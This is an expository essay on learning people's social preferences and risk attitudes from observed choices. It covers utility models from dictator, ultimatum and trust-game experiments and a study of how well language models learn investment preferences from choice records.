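# Learning human social preferences from observed choices

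## What it means to learn social preferences from choices

Software that divides money, organs or risk on people's behalf needs to estimate how much those people care about what others get. Economists call this concern a person's social preferences, meaning the weight she gives to other people's payoffs and her attitude to how payoffs are distributed across the group. Hardly anyone knows these weights as numbers, so the software has to use a record of the person's past choices to predict her next choice or make a better one for her.

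*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) reports an experiment with a small version of the task. Students at Goethe University Frankfurt each chose 30 times between two ways of splitting points with an anonymous partner. An algorithm trained only on those 30 choices then made a 31st choice for the student, between two splits the student had not seen before. The result counted towards both partners' earnings.

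AI researchers call this kind of work value learning, which means having a system infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, instead of writing its goals by hand. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the system must learn an explicit specification of the values from human demonstrations. The Frankfurt algorithm would not meet this definition, since it produced a decision but no explicit specification of values.

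The usual argument for inferring preferences from choices is that preferences are hard to specify directly. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues make this argument in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes it for complex domains. Economists call the inference revealed preference. If a person could have had Y and took X, she presumably wanted X more. This is uncertain because she may have misread the numbers, clicked at random, or cared about something that the numbers leave out.

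### The dictator game and the ultimatum game

In a dictator game, one person, the dictator, divides money between herself and a receiver who has no say. The Frankfurt students played a binary version, in which the dictator picks one of two fixed splits. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) explains that such a simple game is useful because the receiver cannot retaliate or bargain, and the dictator has no next move to plan for. Her choice is therefore evidence about outcome-based preferences, meaning preferences over who ends up with what, regardless of how that outcome came about.

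The binary version also avoids a problem with the more familiar one, in which the dictator divides a fixed sum. If she has $10, each dollar she gives away, up to an even split, raises the receiver's payoff and narrows the gap between them. Generosity and a dislike of inequality then lead to the same gift. The binary version uses ready-made splits whose totals can differ, which gives an experimenter some chance of distinguishing the two motives.

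In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) collected results from several countries. About 71 percent of offers gave the responder between 40 and 50 percent of the sum, under 4 percent gave her less than 20 percent, and responders frequently rejected low offers. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive amount and the proposer would offer next to nothing.

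These choices are harder to interpret as evidence about preferences than a dictator's. A proposer who offers half may care about the responder, or may only fear a rejection. The responder doesn't have to anticipate a reaction, because the game ends with her, but she is answering someone who has just treated her well or badly. Charness and Rabin raised this objection in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002) against theories that explained rejections by a taste for equality. Rejecting a mean offer equalises payoffs at zero, but it also punishes the proposer, and the rejection alone cannot show which the responder wanted.

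### A utility function for two people

Turning choices into numbers takes a utility function, an equation that assigns to each situation a number for how much the person values it. For two people, Klockmann and colleagues and several other groups use this one:

u = (1 − αs − βr) × own payoff + (αs + βr) × other's payoff

Here s equals 1 if the other person has more and 0 otherwise, while r equals 1 if the chooser has more and 0 otherwise. The two switches are never on together, so the equation is really two simpler ones:

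- when the chooser is ahead, u = (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff;
- when she is behind, u = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × other's payoff.

β is the share of weight she gives to the other person's payoff when she has more, and α is the share when she has less. If β = 0.5, she values a point for the other person as much as a point for herself. The signs of α and β define types of people, which Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) set out in full in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*.

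| Signs | Type | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0, β = 0 | Selfish | Ignores the other's payoff |
| α > 0, β > 0 | Altruistic | Gives up something to raise the other's payoff, ahead or behind |
| α < 0, β = 0 | Envious | Gives up something to lower the other's payoff when behind, ignores it when ahead |
| α < 0, β > 0 | Averse to differences | Lowers the other's payoff when behind, raises it when ahead |
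| α < 0, β < 0 | Spiteful | Gives up something to lower the other's payoff, ahead or behind |

The table omits one combination, a positive α with a negative β, which would describe someone who is kind only to people richer than herself. Bruhin and colleagues call this combination implausible and did not expect to find it.

The equation draws on both of the older papers. Fehr and Schmidt started from the chooser's own payoff and subtracted a penalty for inequality, equal to a times the gap when she is behind and b times the gap when she is ahead. When she is ahead, this equals (1 − b) × own payoff + b × other's payoff, so their b is β. When she is behind, it equals (1 + a) × own payoff − a × other's payoff, so α is −a. This change of sign can confuse readers who move between papers, because Fehr and Schmidt also write their a as α, and in their notation a positive α means envy.

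Fehr and Schmidt also restricted the numbers by assuming that nobody enjoys being ahead, and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. (They did believe that some people enjoy being ahead, but left them out because such people would hardly change the outcomes of the experiments in question.) Charness and Rabin wrote the weighted sum in roughly its present form, without these restrictions, and added a term that lowers the weight on someone who has misbehaved. They lifted the restrictions because, in their own experiments with 467 participants and 29 games, about half of the subjects made sacrifices that increased inequality, as long as the sacrifice cost little and raised the total. A system built on Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions cannot describe a person who pays to help someone already better off, and would have to treat her choices as mistakes.

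A worked example shows how a choice pins down a number. Option X gives the chooser 800 points and the other person 200. Option Y gives them 600 and 500. The chooser is ahead in both, so only β matters:

- u(X) = (1 − β) × 800 + β × 200 = 800 − 600β
- u(Y) = (1 − β) × 600 + β × 500 = 600 − 100β

X is worth more as long as 800 − 600β exceeds 600 − 100β, which holds for β below 0.4. Above 0.4 she prefers Y, and at exactly 0.4 both options are worth 560 to her. Someone who takes Y has therefore placed her β above 0.4, if she chose without error. Other pairs of options, with a higher or lower price for helping, put the dividing line elsewhere, and a run of such choices closes in on the number. (Real choices are noisy, and estimation has to allow for that.)

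Neither answer gives any information about α, because the chooser is never behind. Learning about α requires a game in which she is. In one of the Frankfurt pairs, the dictator could take 350 points for herself and 680 for the receiver, or 310 and 1,060. By the same arithmetic, she is indifferent between the two at an α of about 0.095. A dictator who dislikes differences takes the first option, which pays her more and has the smaller gap. A mild altruist takes the second, giving up 40 points so that the receiver, who is already richer, gets 380 more.

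Even precise values of α and β don't identify a person's motive. In the example, Y has the higher total (1,100 against 1,000) and the smaller gap (100 against 600), so a person might choose it out of kindness, out of discomfort at being ahead, or because she dislikes waste. Stanley and colleagues use utility functions with separate terms for altruism, envy and guilt, where guilt is the discomfort of having more. If payoffs enter such a function linearly, though, people with different motives can be indistinguishable. Suppose one person has a weight of 0.8 on her own payoff, 0.2 for altruism, 0.2 for guilt and no envy, and another has 0.6 on her own payoff, 0.4 for altruism, no guilt and 0.2 for envy. Both give the other's payoff a weight of 0.4 when ahead and 0.2 when behind, so under these assumptions no set of two-option games could tell them apart. Stanley and colleagues let large payoffs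 and large gaps count more or less than proportionally, which makes the two people distinguishable, but the distinction then depends on specifying the shape of that curve correctly.

It seems safest to read α and β as a summary of how someone trades her own money against another person's. That summary may be enough for a system that only has to make more trades of the same kind.

### Three different targets

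Predicting what a person will choose, inferring the preference behind the choice, and finding out what she would want a system to do for her are separate tasks. A system can succeed at one and fail at the next. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) distinguishes the first two. A forward model predicts what people will do, given their preferences, and an inverse model infers what they need or want from what they did.

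Predictions are easy to check by holding back some choices and counting how many were predicted correctly, but a recovered preference can't be checked this way because nobody can observe a person's true β. Suppose a student takes 800 and 200 because she always clicks on the option with the larger first number and never looks at the second. A system that has learned this habit will predict her choices very well, but one built on the assumption that she weighed both numbers will estimate her β at below 0.4, which may be quite wrong.

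Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The simplest is that people plan optimally for what they want. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* starts from this assumption and then relaxes it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax it differently, to allow for people who are still learning how to get what they want. Standard methods assume that people are close to optimal, so they infer the wrong preferences from a learner's early mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' predictor instead infers the goal of a learner who starts out badly and improves, under one of two assumptions about how the learner improves. For the algorithms they study, they either prove guarantees about recovering the learner's goal or show that no guarantee is possible.

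It is even harder to infer what the person would want a system to do. Suppose her β really is 0.3, so she knowingly takes X when the money is hers. She might still think that software dividing a bonus between her and a colleague should pick 600 and 500, but we cannot tell from her dictator choices. Klockmann and colleagues warn against simply imitating behaviour. They argue that most people are not ideal models of ethical agents and that a system that copies them risks reproducing their unfairness, so designers should also build in explicit moral guidelines.

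That warning is reasonable, but it is mostly about fairness and only partly about what the dictator wants. When Klockmann and colleagues asked the dictators about the 31st decision, they rated it an average of 4.3 out of 5 for matching their true preferences and 4.0 for satisfaction. These are self-reports about one decision, from the people it was meant to suit. Still, imitation does not seem to have served the dictators badly. The receivers had grounds for complaint, if anyone did, and a record of the dictators' choices contains no information about what receivers would accept.

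The recorded choices also mix the targets together. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* points out that people often change their behaviour in response to a system, based on their best guess about how it works. Someone who knows that her choices train an algorithm may choose partly to teach it, and the difference between those choices and the ones she would otherwise have made is the training effect.

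### Fitting a model or training a classifier

There are two quite different ways to learn from the same 30 choices. One is to fit the utility function by finding the α and β that make the person's choices most likely, along with a number for how noisy those choices are. These values describe her, and we can predict her 31st choice by putting the new payoffs into the equation.

The Frankfurt algorithm, by contrast, "did not build models or estimate parameters", as Klockmann and colleagues put it. It was a random forest, a standard tool for sorting cases into classes, with ten decision trees for each dictator. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the data, such as whether the receiver gets fewer than 300 points in option X. Each tree could use eight numbers: the four payoffs, and the sum and the difference of the payoffs in each option. The algorithm trained each tree on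 a random part of the dictator's choices and considered only a few of the eight numbers at each branch, so that the trees differed. It then predicted the dictator's choice by a vote of the trees. Klockmann and colleagues did estimate α and β from the same choices for their own analysis, but the algorithm never used the estimates.

They trained the forest on 24 of each dictator's choices and tested it on the other six. Across 161 dictators, it predicted about 81.8 percent of those choices correctly. The dictators chose the option that paid them at least as much as the alternative about 67 percent of the time, so a rule that always predicts the selfish option would reach that accuracy without learning anything. The forest beat that rule by about 15 percentage points, so it clearly learned something about individuals, though less than the 81.8 percent figure alone might suggest.

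A classifier has the advantage of assuming little about the form of a person's preferences. If a dictator refuses ever to leave the receiver with fewer than 200 points, a tree can learn that rule, but the linear utility function cannot represent it. The classifier is less reliable when the situation changes. Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game is offered 20 points out of 100, and her α is −0.4. Accepting is worth 1.4 × 20 − 0.4 × 80, or −4, and rejecting is worth 0, so the utility function predicts that she will reject. The forest could be given the same payoffs, but none of its training choices included an option that left both people with nothing, so its prediction would depend on thresholds it had learned from other trade-offs.

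The equation's prediction may also be wrong. Charness and Rabin found that people put a weight close to zero on the payoff of someone who is ahead of them, as long as that person has done them no harm, and that the weight falls after mistreatment. With an α learned from dictator games, in which nobody has mistreated anybody, the equation could easily predict that a responder will accept an offer that in fact insults her. Stanley and colleagues point out more generally that a utility function can only recover distinctions it can represent. When a motive has no term of its own, the other terms absorb its effects, and the estimates can be stable but misleading. They therefore compared 526 candidate functions instead of adopting an existing one.

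People can inspect the parameters of a fitted model. If they decide that a system should be fairer than the person it learned from, they can see that β is 0.2 and raise it. A random forest has no such parameter, so they would have to change the choices it was trained on or overrule its decisions one at a time.

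## Inferring altruism and fairness from two-option allocations

People who face the same two options twice do not always choose the same one, especially when they like both about equally. To estimate α and β from real choices, a researcher needs a rule that turns utilities into probabilities. Bruhin and colleagues and Stanley and colleagues both use a random utility model, in which a person usually, but not always, chooses the option she values more, and errs more often when the options are close in value. For two options X and Y, the rule is:

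probability of X = exp(σ × u(X)) / [exp(σ × u(X)) + exp(σ × u(Y))]

The number σ measures how sensitive her choice is to a difference in utility. If σ is 0, she picks each option half the time, whatever the two are worth to her, and as σ grows she takes the better option more and more reliably. Its size depends on the units. With payoffs in the hundreds and σ = 0.01, an advantage of 100 makes her choose the better option about 73 percent of the time, and an advantage of 300 about 95 percent. (Stanley and colleagues divide utility by a "temperature" instead of multiplying it by σ, so a σ of 0.01 is a temperature of 100.)

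### What one choice reveals about β

In the earlier pair, X pays the chooser 800 and the other person 200, while Y pays the chooser 600 and the other person 500. Suppose an observer knows the chooser's β is either 0.2 or 0.5, considers the two equally likely, and assumes σ is 0.01.

| | If β = 0.2 | If β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| u(X) | 680 | 500 |
| u(Y) | 580 | 550 |
| Probability that she takes Y | 0.27 | 0.62 |

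She takes Y, the fairer option. Someone with a β of 0.5 is about 2.3 times as likely to make that choice as someone with a β of 0.2. Using Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the odds in favor of β = 0.5 by this factor, raising them from 1:1 to 2.3:1. The probability of β = 0.5 therefore rises from 0.50 to about 0.70. If she takes Y again in the same game, it rises to about 0.84. If she takes X the second time, it falls to about 0.54.

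The answer depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.1, a single Y would almost settle the question, and if it were 0, no number of Ys would change the observer's beliefs. Nobody knows σ in advance, so both groups of researchers estimate it along with the weights.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent across choices. If someone is in a generous mood for ten minutes, or keeps clicking on the right-hand option, the calculation overstates how much evidence their choices provide. Bruhin and colleagues simulated errors that carry over from game to game and found that these strongly biased the estimates for individuals, but not for groups.

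### Games that separate altruism from dislike of inequality

More choices don't help distinguish altruism from fairness if they all come from games with a fixed sum, like the earlier division of $10. Suppose a dictator holds 800 of 1,000 points and can give 100 of them to the receiver, which narrows the gap by 200. An altruist who values each of the receiver's points at 0.4 of her own gains the equivalent of 40 points, which partly offsets the 100 she gives up. An egalitarian who places no value on the receiver's points, but would give up 0.2 of her own to shrink the gap by one, also gains 40. The two will make the same choice about every transfer up to an even split, so observing more of these games won't show which one the dictator is.

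Altruism and fairness lead to different choices when the chooser is behind and the total can change. Suppose she can choose either 500 for herself and 600 for the other person, or 450 for herself and 900 for the other person. With an α of 0.2, the first option is worth 520 to her and the second 540, so she gives up 50 points to benefit someone who already has more. With an α of −0.2, the first is worth 480 and the second 360, so she keeps the 50 points and the smaller gap.

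Taking the second option is good evidence of altruism, but taking the first is only weak evidence of envy, because anyone with an α below about 0.14 takes it, including a selfish person and a mild altruist with an α of 0.1. Detecting envy requires another game, such as a choice between 500 points for the chooser with 900 for the other person, and 470 with 600. Only someone with an α below about −0.11 will give up 30 points to reduce the other person's payoff by 300.

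Bruhin and colleagues designed their experiment on this principle. Their 39 dictator games came in three sets of 13. The chooser was behind under both options in one set, ahead under both in another, and ahead under one option but behind under the other in the third. Within each set, they varied the price of changing the other person's payoff. The games could identify weights between −3 and 1, and were most precise near zero, where a small difference determines whether a person counts as altruistic, selfish or envious.

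Another 78 games measured reciprocity, meaning kindness in return for kindness and harm in return for harm. They repeated the dictator games but added an earlier move by the other player. In one game, the other player could have taken 530 points and left the chooser 550. Instead, she let the chooser pick between 1,050 for the chooser and 270 for the other player, or 690 for the chooser and 390 for the other player. A chooser who takes the second option here, but not when the same pair appears without the earlier move, is rewarding the favour. Two more parameters, γ after a kind move and δ after an unkind one, raise or lower the weight on the other player's payoff.

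### The preference types in Zurich

Two hundred students from two Zurich universities made all 117 decisions in February 2010, and 174 of the students returned three months later to repeat them. Bruhin and colleagues drew three of each student's decisions at random and paid them out at one Swiss franc per 100 points. They dropped 14 students who had switched back and forth as the price of helping rose, which left 160 people in the results.

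Treating everyone as one average person, they estimated a β of 0.26 and an α of 0.08 in the first session, and almost the same values in the second. When ahead, a person with weight β will give up as many as β/(1 − β) points to give the other person one point, or a third of a point if β is 0.25. When behind, the average student would give up about a tenth of a point.

The average estimates describe individuals poorly. Both weights are positive, which implies that nobody would pay to make the other person poorer except by mistake, yet at some prices up to a fifth of the students did. Bruhin and colleagues therefore fitted a finite mixture model, which assumes that the population consists of a few types, each with its own weights and σ. The model estimates these parameters together with each type's share of the population and the probability that each person belongs to each type. Researchers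 don't have to specify in advance that one type is selfish or another fair.

A model with three types sorted the students most cleanly. (The weights in the last two columns follow from the prices.)

| Type | Share | Pays to give the other $1 when ahead | Pays to give the other $1 when behind | β | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents | 0.46 | 0.16 |
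| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | nothing reliable | pays to lower it instead | near 0 | strongly negative |

These shares can serve as prior probabilities when judging a new person. If σ is 0.01 for everyone, choosing 600 and 500 over 800 and 200 once raises the probability that she is a strong altruist from 0.40 to about 0.67.

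The most surprising result is that the table has no selfish type. When Bruhin and colleagues simulated data that contained a selfish type, their method found it. They list earlier studies that classed 44, 47 and 54 percent of participants as selfish, and suggest that many of those people were moderate altruists whom the games could not detect. This is plausible, because someone willing to pay 15 cents to give another person a dollar would look selfish in an experiment where the lowest price is 30 cents. Participants classed as selfish in such a study may only have been unwilling to give at the prices offered.

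The games may also have hidden a type of person who dislikes both being ahead and being behind. Nobody in Zurich was assigned to such a group, whereas Kerschbamer and Müller, cited by Bruhin and colleagues, found this pattern in about two thirds of 3,500 people in a German internet panel. Young and educated people seem to mind inequality less, which may explain part of the difference. But the games used for the Zurich estimates also offered only unequal splits, so a student who wanted an equal one could not choose it.

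### Stability over time and in other games

After three months, neither the weights nor the shares of the three types had changed by a statistically significant amount. Models with two or four types were much less stable, which is one reason to prefer three. Individuals' classifications were less stable than the types themselves. Of the 160 students, 121 (76 percent) fell into the same type both times, compared with about 42 percent expected if the model had assigned them at random in the same proportions. People averse to being behind were classified least consistently, and only 56.5 percent of those with that label in May had also had it in February.

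A harder test is whether the weights predict behaviour in games that weren't used to estimate them. In the second session the students also played ten trust games. If the first player declines to trust, both get 600. If she trusts, the second player either keeps 1,200 and leaves her nothing, or honours the trust, which gives the first player 900 and the second 1,200 minus a cost. If the cost is 300, honouring the trust gives both players 900, which is worth 900 to any second player. Keeping everything is worth 1,200 × (1 − β), or about 650 to a strong altruist and 1,040 to a moderate one. The model therefore predicts that strong altruists will usually honour the trust and moderate altruists usually won't.

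Bruhin and colleagues found that personality, intelligence, age, income and similar characteristics explained 5.9 percent of the variance in trustworthiness. Adding the predictions from the three types raised this to 34.9 percent. Separate weights for each of the 160 students did no better than the types, and using both raised the figure only to 37.4 percent. The results were similar in two games in which students could pay to reward or punish another player. Personal characteristics explained 3.5 percent of the variance, adding the types raised this to 26.7 percent, and adding the individual weights as well raised it to 30.2 percent.

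Estimating weights separately for each of the 160 people probably helps so little because even 117 choices leave an individual's weights noisy, and grouping similar people averages out some of that noise. For a system that has only a few choices from each user, it may work better to identify which kind of person the user resembles than to estimate their weights from scratch.

The predictions were wrong about both trust and punishment. The students averse to being behind put no positive weight on the other player's payoff, so they should never have honoured trust, but at low and moderate costs they did so about as often as the moderate altruists. Neither altruistic type should have punished anyone, but both punished players who had made a plainly unfair choice. Bruhin and colleagues think that kindness and unkindness were more obvious in these games than in the ones they had used for estimation,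 where γ and δ had come out small next to α and β. If people react more strongly to intentions that are easier to see, a small δ in one game does not guarantee a small δ in another.

### How people infer each other's motives

*Inferring Hidden Motives* uses the same kind of game to study how an ordinary person works out what someone else cares about. Stanley and colleagues model this person as a Bayesian observer who starts with a spread of beliefs about the chooser's weights. After each choice, the observer gives more probability to weights that made the choice likely, then carries the updated beliefs into the next round. This is the calculation with β above, extended from two candidate values to a grid of hundreds.

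In simulations, noisier choices made altruism harder to estimate. After 24 random games, the observers' estimates of altruism correlated at 0.89 with the true values. Over the last rounds, the correlation was about 0.93 to 0.95 for consistent choosers and about 0.80 to 0.84 for erratic ones.

Stanley and colleagues then had 83 students watch four programmed characters and predict their choices. One character valued both players' payoffs equally, one cared only about its own, one wanted more for itself and less for the other player, and one tried to lose. The researchers scored each model by how much probability it gave to the students' predictions (lower is better). The Bayesian observer scored 5,811, compared with 10,684 for a version that never updated its beliefs and 12,058 for one that used only the last choice.

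These two comparisons are less impressive than they look because both rival models did worse than a coin toss. With 160 predictions from each student, a model that gave every prediction a probability of one half would score about 9,200. A better comparison is with observers who sort people into a few types. Stanley and colleagues tried more than 15,000 such models, and the best scored about 8,470, still far behind the Bayesian observer, whose score amounts to a typical probability of about 65 percent for the student's actual prediction.

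This is compatible with the Zurich results, where three types accounted for nearly all the behavior. Bruhin and colleagues grouped choosers by what they did, while Stanley and colleagues studied what observers believe about choosers. The students seem to have judged the four characters by degrees, even though the characters were four distinct types. That is reasonable after watching only a few choices, because an observer doesn't yet know which types exist.

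### A richer utility function

In a second experiment, 73 students played the games with each other, alternating between choosing and predicting. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5, which allows 625 different games. Stanley and colleagues fitted their 526 candidate utility functions to the data, with a penalty for extra parameters. The top-ranked function had seven parameters: weights for self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, and three exponents that let large amounts count more or less than proportionally. Fehr and Schmidt's function ranked 292nd. Charness and Rabin's ranked 268th, but the version tested ruled out negative weights on the other person's payoff. It therefore could not represent the envious people whom Bruhin and colleagues had found with a very similar equation.

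On average, the choosers' weights were 0.68 for self-interest, 0.05 for altruism, 0.26 for guilt and 0.02 for envy. Stanley and colleagues stress that guilt outweighs envy, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. Setting the exponents aside, these averages correspond to a β of about 0.42 and an α of about 0.04. In the Zurich estimates, too, people gave the other person's payoff much more weight when they were ahead than when they were behind. As predictors, the students had at first expected each other to show more envy than guilt.

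Stanley and colleagues report that a third of the choosers had a negative altruism weight, which they call sadistic or spiteful. This interpretation needs more caution. If the exponents are close to 1, a person with an altruism weight of −0.1 and a guilt weight of 0.3 still puts a positive weight of 0.2 on the other's payoff whenever she is ahead. Many people with a negative altruism weight may therefore help others quite readily.

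They also report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. That figure averages the individual ratios of only 30 of the choosers, and a few people with an altruism weight near zero can make such an average very high. In the same 30 people, self-interest made up 75.5 percent of the two weights combined, a ratio of about three to one.

More flexible functions are also harder to estimate precisely. Stanley and colleagues simulated choosers with known weights, gave each of them 60 games, and then estimated the weights from their choices. For the seven-parameter function, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for altruism, 0.71 for envy, 0.60 for guilt, and below 0.4 for two of the exponents. For a two-parameter function, the average correlation was 0.89. The seven-parameter function can describe distinctions that the two-parameter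 one misses, but 60 choices are too few to measure some of them well in any one person. If I used it to decide on a single user's behalf, I would trust its altruism estimate and treat the rest as rough.

### Small stakes and the menu of options

Both experiments involved little money. Giving up 200 points in Zurich cost two francs, and only if the computer drew that decision as one of the three it paid out. Stanley and colleagues' students received course credit and no cash. Bruhin and colleagues reply that small kindnesses matter in their own right, since much of everyday life consists of giving directions to a stranger or a few minutes to a colleague. This is a fair defence of the estimates as a description of small favours, but it gives no reason to expect the same weights when a salary is at stake.

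Stanley and colleagues designed their games to leave out intentions, but the students who played knew they might meet the same person again. The researchers accept that some students may have been generous for that reason, which would make their choices a less pure measure of altruism than choices in a single anonymous game.

A more basic objection is that generosity depends on which other options are available. John List and Nicholas Bardsley separately ran dictator games in which the dictator could take money from the receiver as well as give it. Fewer dictators gave anything when they could also take. A preference over outcomes cannot easily explain this. A dictator who prefers giving a dollar to giving nothing might switch to taking a dollar when she can, but she should not switch to giving nothing. The random utility model has the same difficulty, because the odds it assigns between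 any two options depend only on those two.

Bruhin and colleagues cite a similar result by Güth, Huck and Müller from a small ultimatum game. When proposers could offer either an even split of 10 and 10 or a split of 17 for themselves and 3 for the responder, 71 percent chose the even split. When 9 for themselves and 11 for the responder replaced the even split, only 33 percent chose it over 17 and 3, although the payoffs had barely changed. A proposer who ignores the risk of rejection prefers 10 and 10 to 17 and 3 if her β is above 0.5, and, with an α of zero, prefers 9 and 11 if her β is above about 0.57. It is hard to believe that 38 percent of people have a β between those two values. Fear of rejection doesn't explain the drop either, since a responder has even less reason to refuse 11 than 10.

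One reply is that the meaning of a choice depends on the other options available. In an ordinary dictator game, keeping everything is the most selfish option. Once the dictator can also take money from the other person, it no longer is, so she can keep everything and still think well of herself. On this view, the giving was real but partly motivated by how the choice looked to others or to the dictator herself. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, treat self-image and social image as motives to examine alongside preferences over the distribution of money.

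Another reply is that the problem affects two-option games less. The chooser doesn't start with a sum of her own, so neither option is labelled as giving or taking. Researchers can also vary the alternatives widely enough that no single menu dominates the estimate. The success of the Zurich weights in the trust games also suggests they captured something more lasting than a reaction to one set of options.

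These replies support using the weights for choices like the ones that produced them, but they offer less support when a new kind of option appears. The dictator and reciprocity games behind the Zurich weights never offered an equal split. If other people choose as Güth, Huck and Müller's proposers did, a system that learned only from those games may well underestimate how many people want an equal split.

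## Inferring attitudes to risk with language models

A language model can predict what a person would want next from a record of their past choices in the prompt, without anyone fitting an equation or training a classifier. Researchers have tested this mostly on attitudes to risk. Gambling with one's own money is a simpler choice than splitting money with a stranger, because nobody else's payoff matters, but a single choice can still have more than one explanation.

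### Two reasons to refuse a gamble

Suppose a woman can either take 40 points for sure or toss a coin for 100 points or nothing. She takes the 40, even though the coin toss would give her 50 on average. She is risk averse in the ordinary sense, since she prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average payoff.

Perhaps each extra point matters less to her than the one before. If an amount is worth its square root to her, 40 points are worth about 6.3 and the coin toss is worth half of 10, or 5, so she takes the 40. Or she may have disappointment aversion, which means she puts extra weight on outcomes that are worse than expected. If every point matters equally to her but she counts the bad outcome double, the coin toss is worth (100 + 2 × 0) / 3, or about 33 points, and she again takes the 40.

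Another choice separates the two explanations. This time she can have 75 for sure, or toss a coin for 100 or 60.

| | Square-root utility | Bad outcome counts double |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 40 | 6.32 | 40 |
| Coin toss for 100 or 0 | 5.00 | 33.3 |
| She takes | the sure 40 | the sure 40 |
| Sure 75 | 8.66 | 75 |
| Coin toss for 100 or 60 | 8.87 | 73.3 |
| She takes | the coin toss | the sure 75 |

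The square-root curve bends sharply near zero but is almost straight between 60 and 100. Someone with that curve values the new gamble at a sure 79 points, close to its average of 80. Someone who counts bad outcomes double does so however small the gap between the outcomes, so she values the gamble at only 73. If a system saw only her first choice and guessed the square root, it would now gamble on her behalf when she would prefer the sure points.

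Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, use a model by the economist Faruk Gul that allows for both motives at once. For two equally likely outcomes it is:

value = [u(better) + (1 + d) × u(worse)] / (2 + d)

When d is 0, both outcomes count equally, and when d is 1, the worse one counts double. A negative d puts more weight on the better outcome, which economists call elation seeking. (Kim and colleagues write β for d, but here β is already the weight when ahead.) Another parameter, ρ, sets how strongly the function u bends. A ρ of 0 gives a straight line and a ρ of 0.5 gives the square root. Kim and colleagues use the term "risk aversion" only for ρ. From an earlier experiment with human subjects, they calculate a median ρ of about 0.45 and a median d of about 0.12, so the typical person had close to square-root utility and gave the worse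 outcome about 1.12 times as much weight as the better one.

### Simulated customers with known preferences

Nobody can observe a real person's true ρ or d, so Kim and colleagues simulated customers whose preferences they already knew. They call their procedure Simulate-Recommend-Evaluate.

To simulate a customer, they pick a ρ and a d and calculate her best choice in a series of investment problems. In each problem she has $100 to spend on two assets. Only one will pay out, at a dollar per unit, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Buying equal numbers of units removes all the risk, while spending everything on the cheaper asset gives the highest average return. The prices change from one problem to the next.

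Kim and colleagues then gave the language model a table of the customer's past choices and 25 new pairs of prices. They asked it to recommend what the customer "likes most", without mentioning ρ, d or the theory behind them. They tested tables of 0, 1, 5, 25 and 125 choices and repeated each request 30 times, because a model's answers vary.

They compare the advice with the customer's true best choices on the same 25 problems, measuring how far apart the two are and how much utility she would lose by following the advice. They also fit a ρ and a d to the recommendations, as if they were the model's own choices, to show which part of her preferences the model missed.

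We can use their equations to estimate how harmful a mistake about d would be. Suppose the assets cost $3 and $6 and the customer's ρ is 0.45.

| Customer's d | Units of the $3 asset | Units of the $6 asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 21.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 10.7 |

For a customer with a d of 0.1, the best portfolio is worth a sure $12.25, and the one recommended in the top row is worth less than 3 cents less. A customer with a d of 0.9 would lose about $1.17 out of $11.12 by following the same recommendation. A model that ignores disappointment aversion therefore does little harm to a typical customer but a good deal to one who strongly dislikes getting the worse outcome.

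### Where each language model failed

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, the newest versions when they collected the data. All three developers have released newer models since.

GPT-5 needed very few examples to give good advice to a typical customer (ρ = 0.45, d = 0.1). After it had seen five of her choices, its recommendations were on average less than 5 percent away from her best ones. Another 120 choices did not improve them, and the same was true for most other kinds of customer. The main exceptions were extreme elation seekers.

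The parameters fitted to GPT-5's recommendations show that it had mostly missed d. With more choices, the fitted ρ moved towards the true value, at least for customers with a ρ of 0.70 or 0.95. The fitted d barely moved for most customers, and for the typical one it stayed at zero even after 125 choices.

GPT-5 also made some cruder mistakes. In one case, it was given a single past choice, in which asset A cost $1.94, asset B cost $6.77, and the customer bought 51 units of A and almost no B. It then recommended spending nearly everything on A, even when A was much more expensive than B. The sensible inference was that she preferred whichever asset was cheaper, since both were equally likely to pay out.

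A long record could also mislead GPT-5. For a customer with a ρ of 0.2 and a d of 0.1, it recommended roughly equal amounts of both assets at almost any prices after seeing 125 choices. This customer minds risk very little, so if one asset cost twice as much as the other, she would want about 20 units of the cheaper one for each unit of the more expensive one.

| Model | Improved between 5 and 125 choices | Failed to improve |
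|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ρ, for the more risk-averse customers | d, for most customers |
| Gemini 2.5 | Advice to customers with the highest d | Advice to most others, which often got worse |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | ρ and d, for most customers | Some customers, in no region that Kim and colleagues single out |

This ranking needs some care because Kim and colleagues compare the models mainly by dividing the error after 125 choices by the error after five, which measures improvement but is a poor guide to accuracy. A model that starts well has less room to improve, and GPT-5's flat results for the typical customer partly reflect a good start. Its failure to learn d is a more convincing weakness, because a model that had learned the preference would have come closer to the right value.

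The choices contained enough information, so identification was not the obstacle for GPT-5. Kim and colleagues gave the same records to three standard machine-learning methods, and the recommendations of all three improved for nearly every kind of customer. With the best method, support vector regression, most customers would lose less than a twentieth as much utility after 125 choices as after five. However, one of the three, a random forest, had trouble recovering d between 0 and 0.3, the range that includes the median person. Klockmann and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm in Frankfurt.

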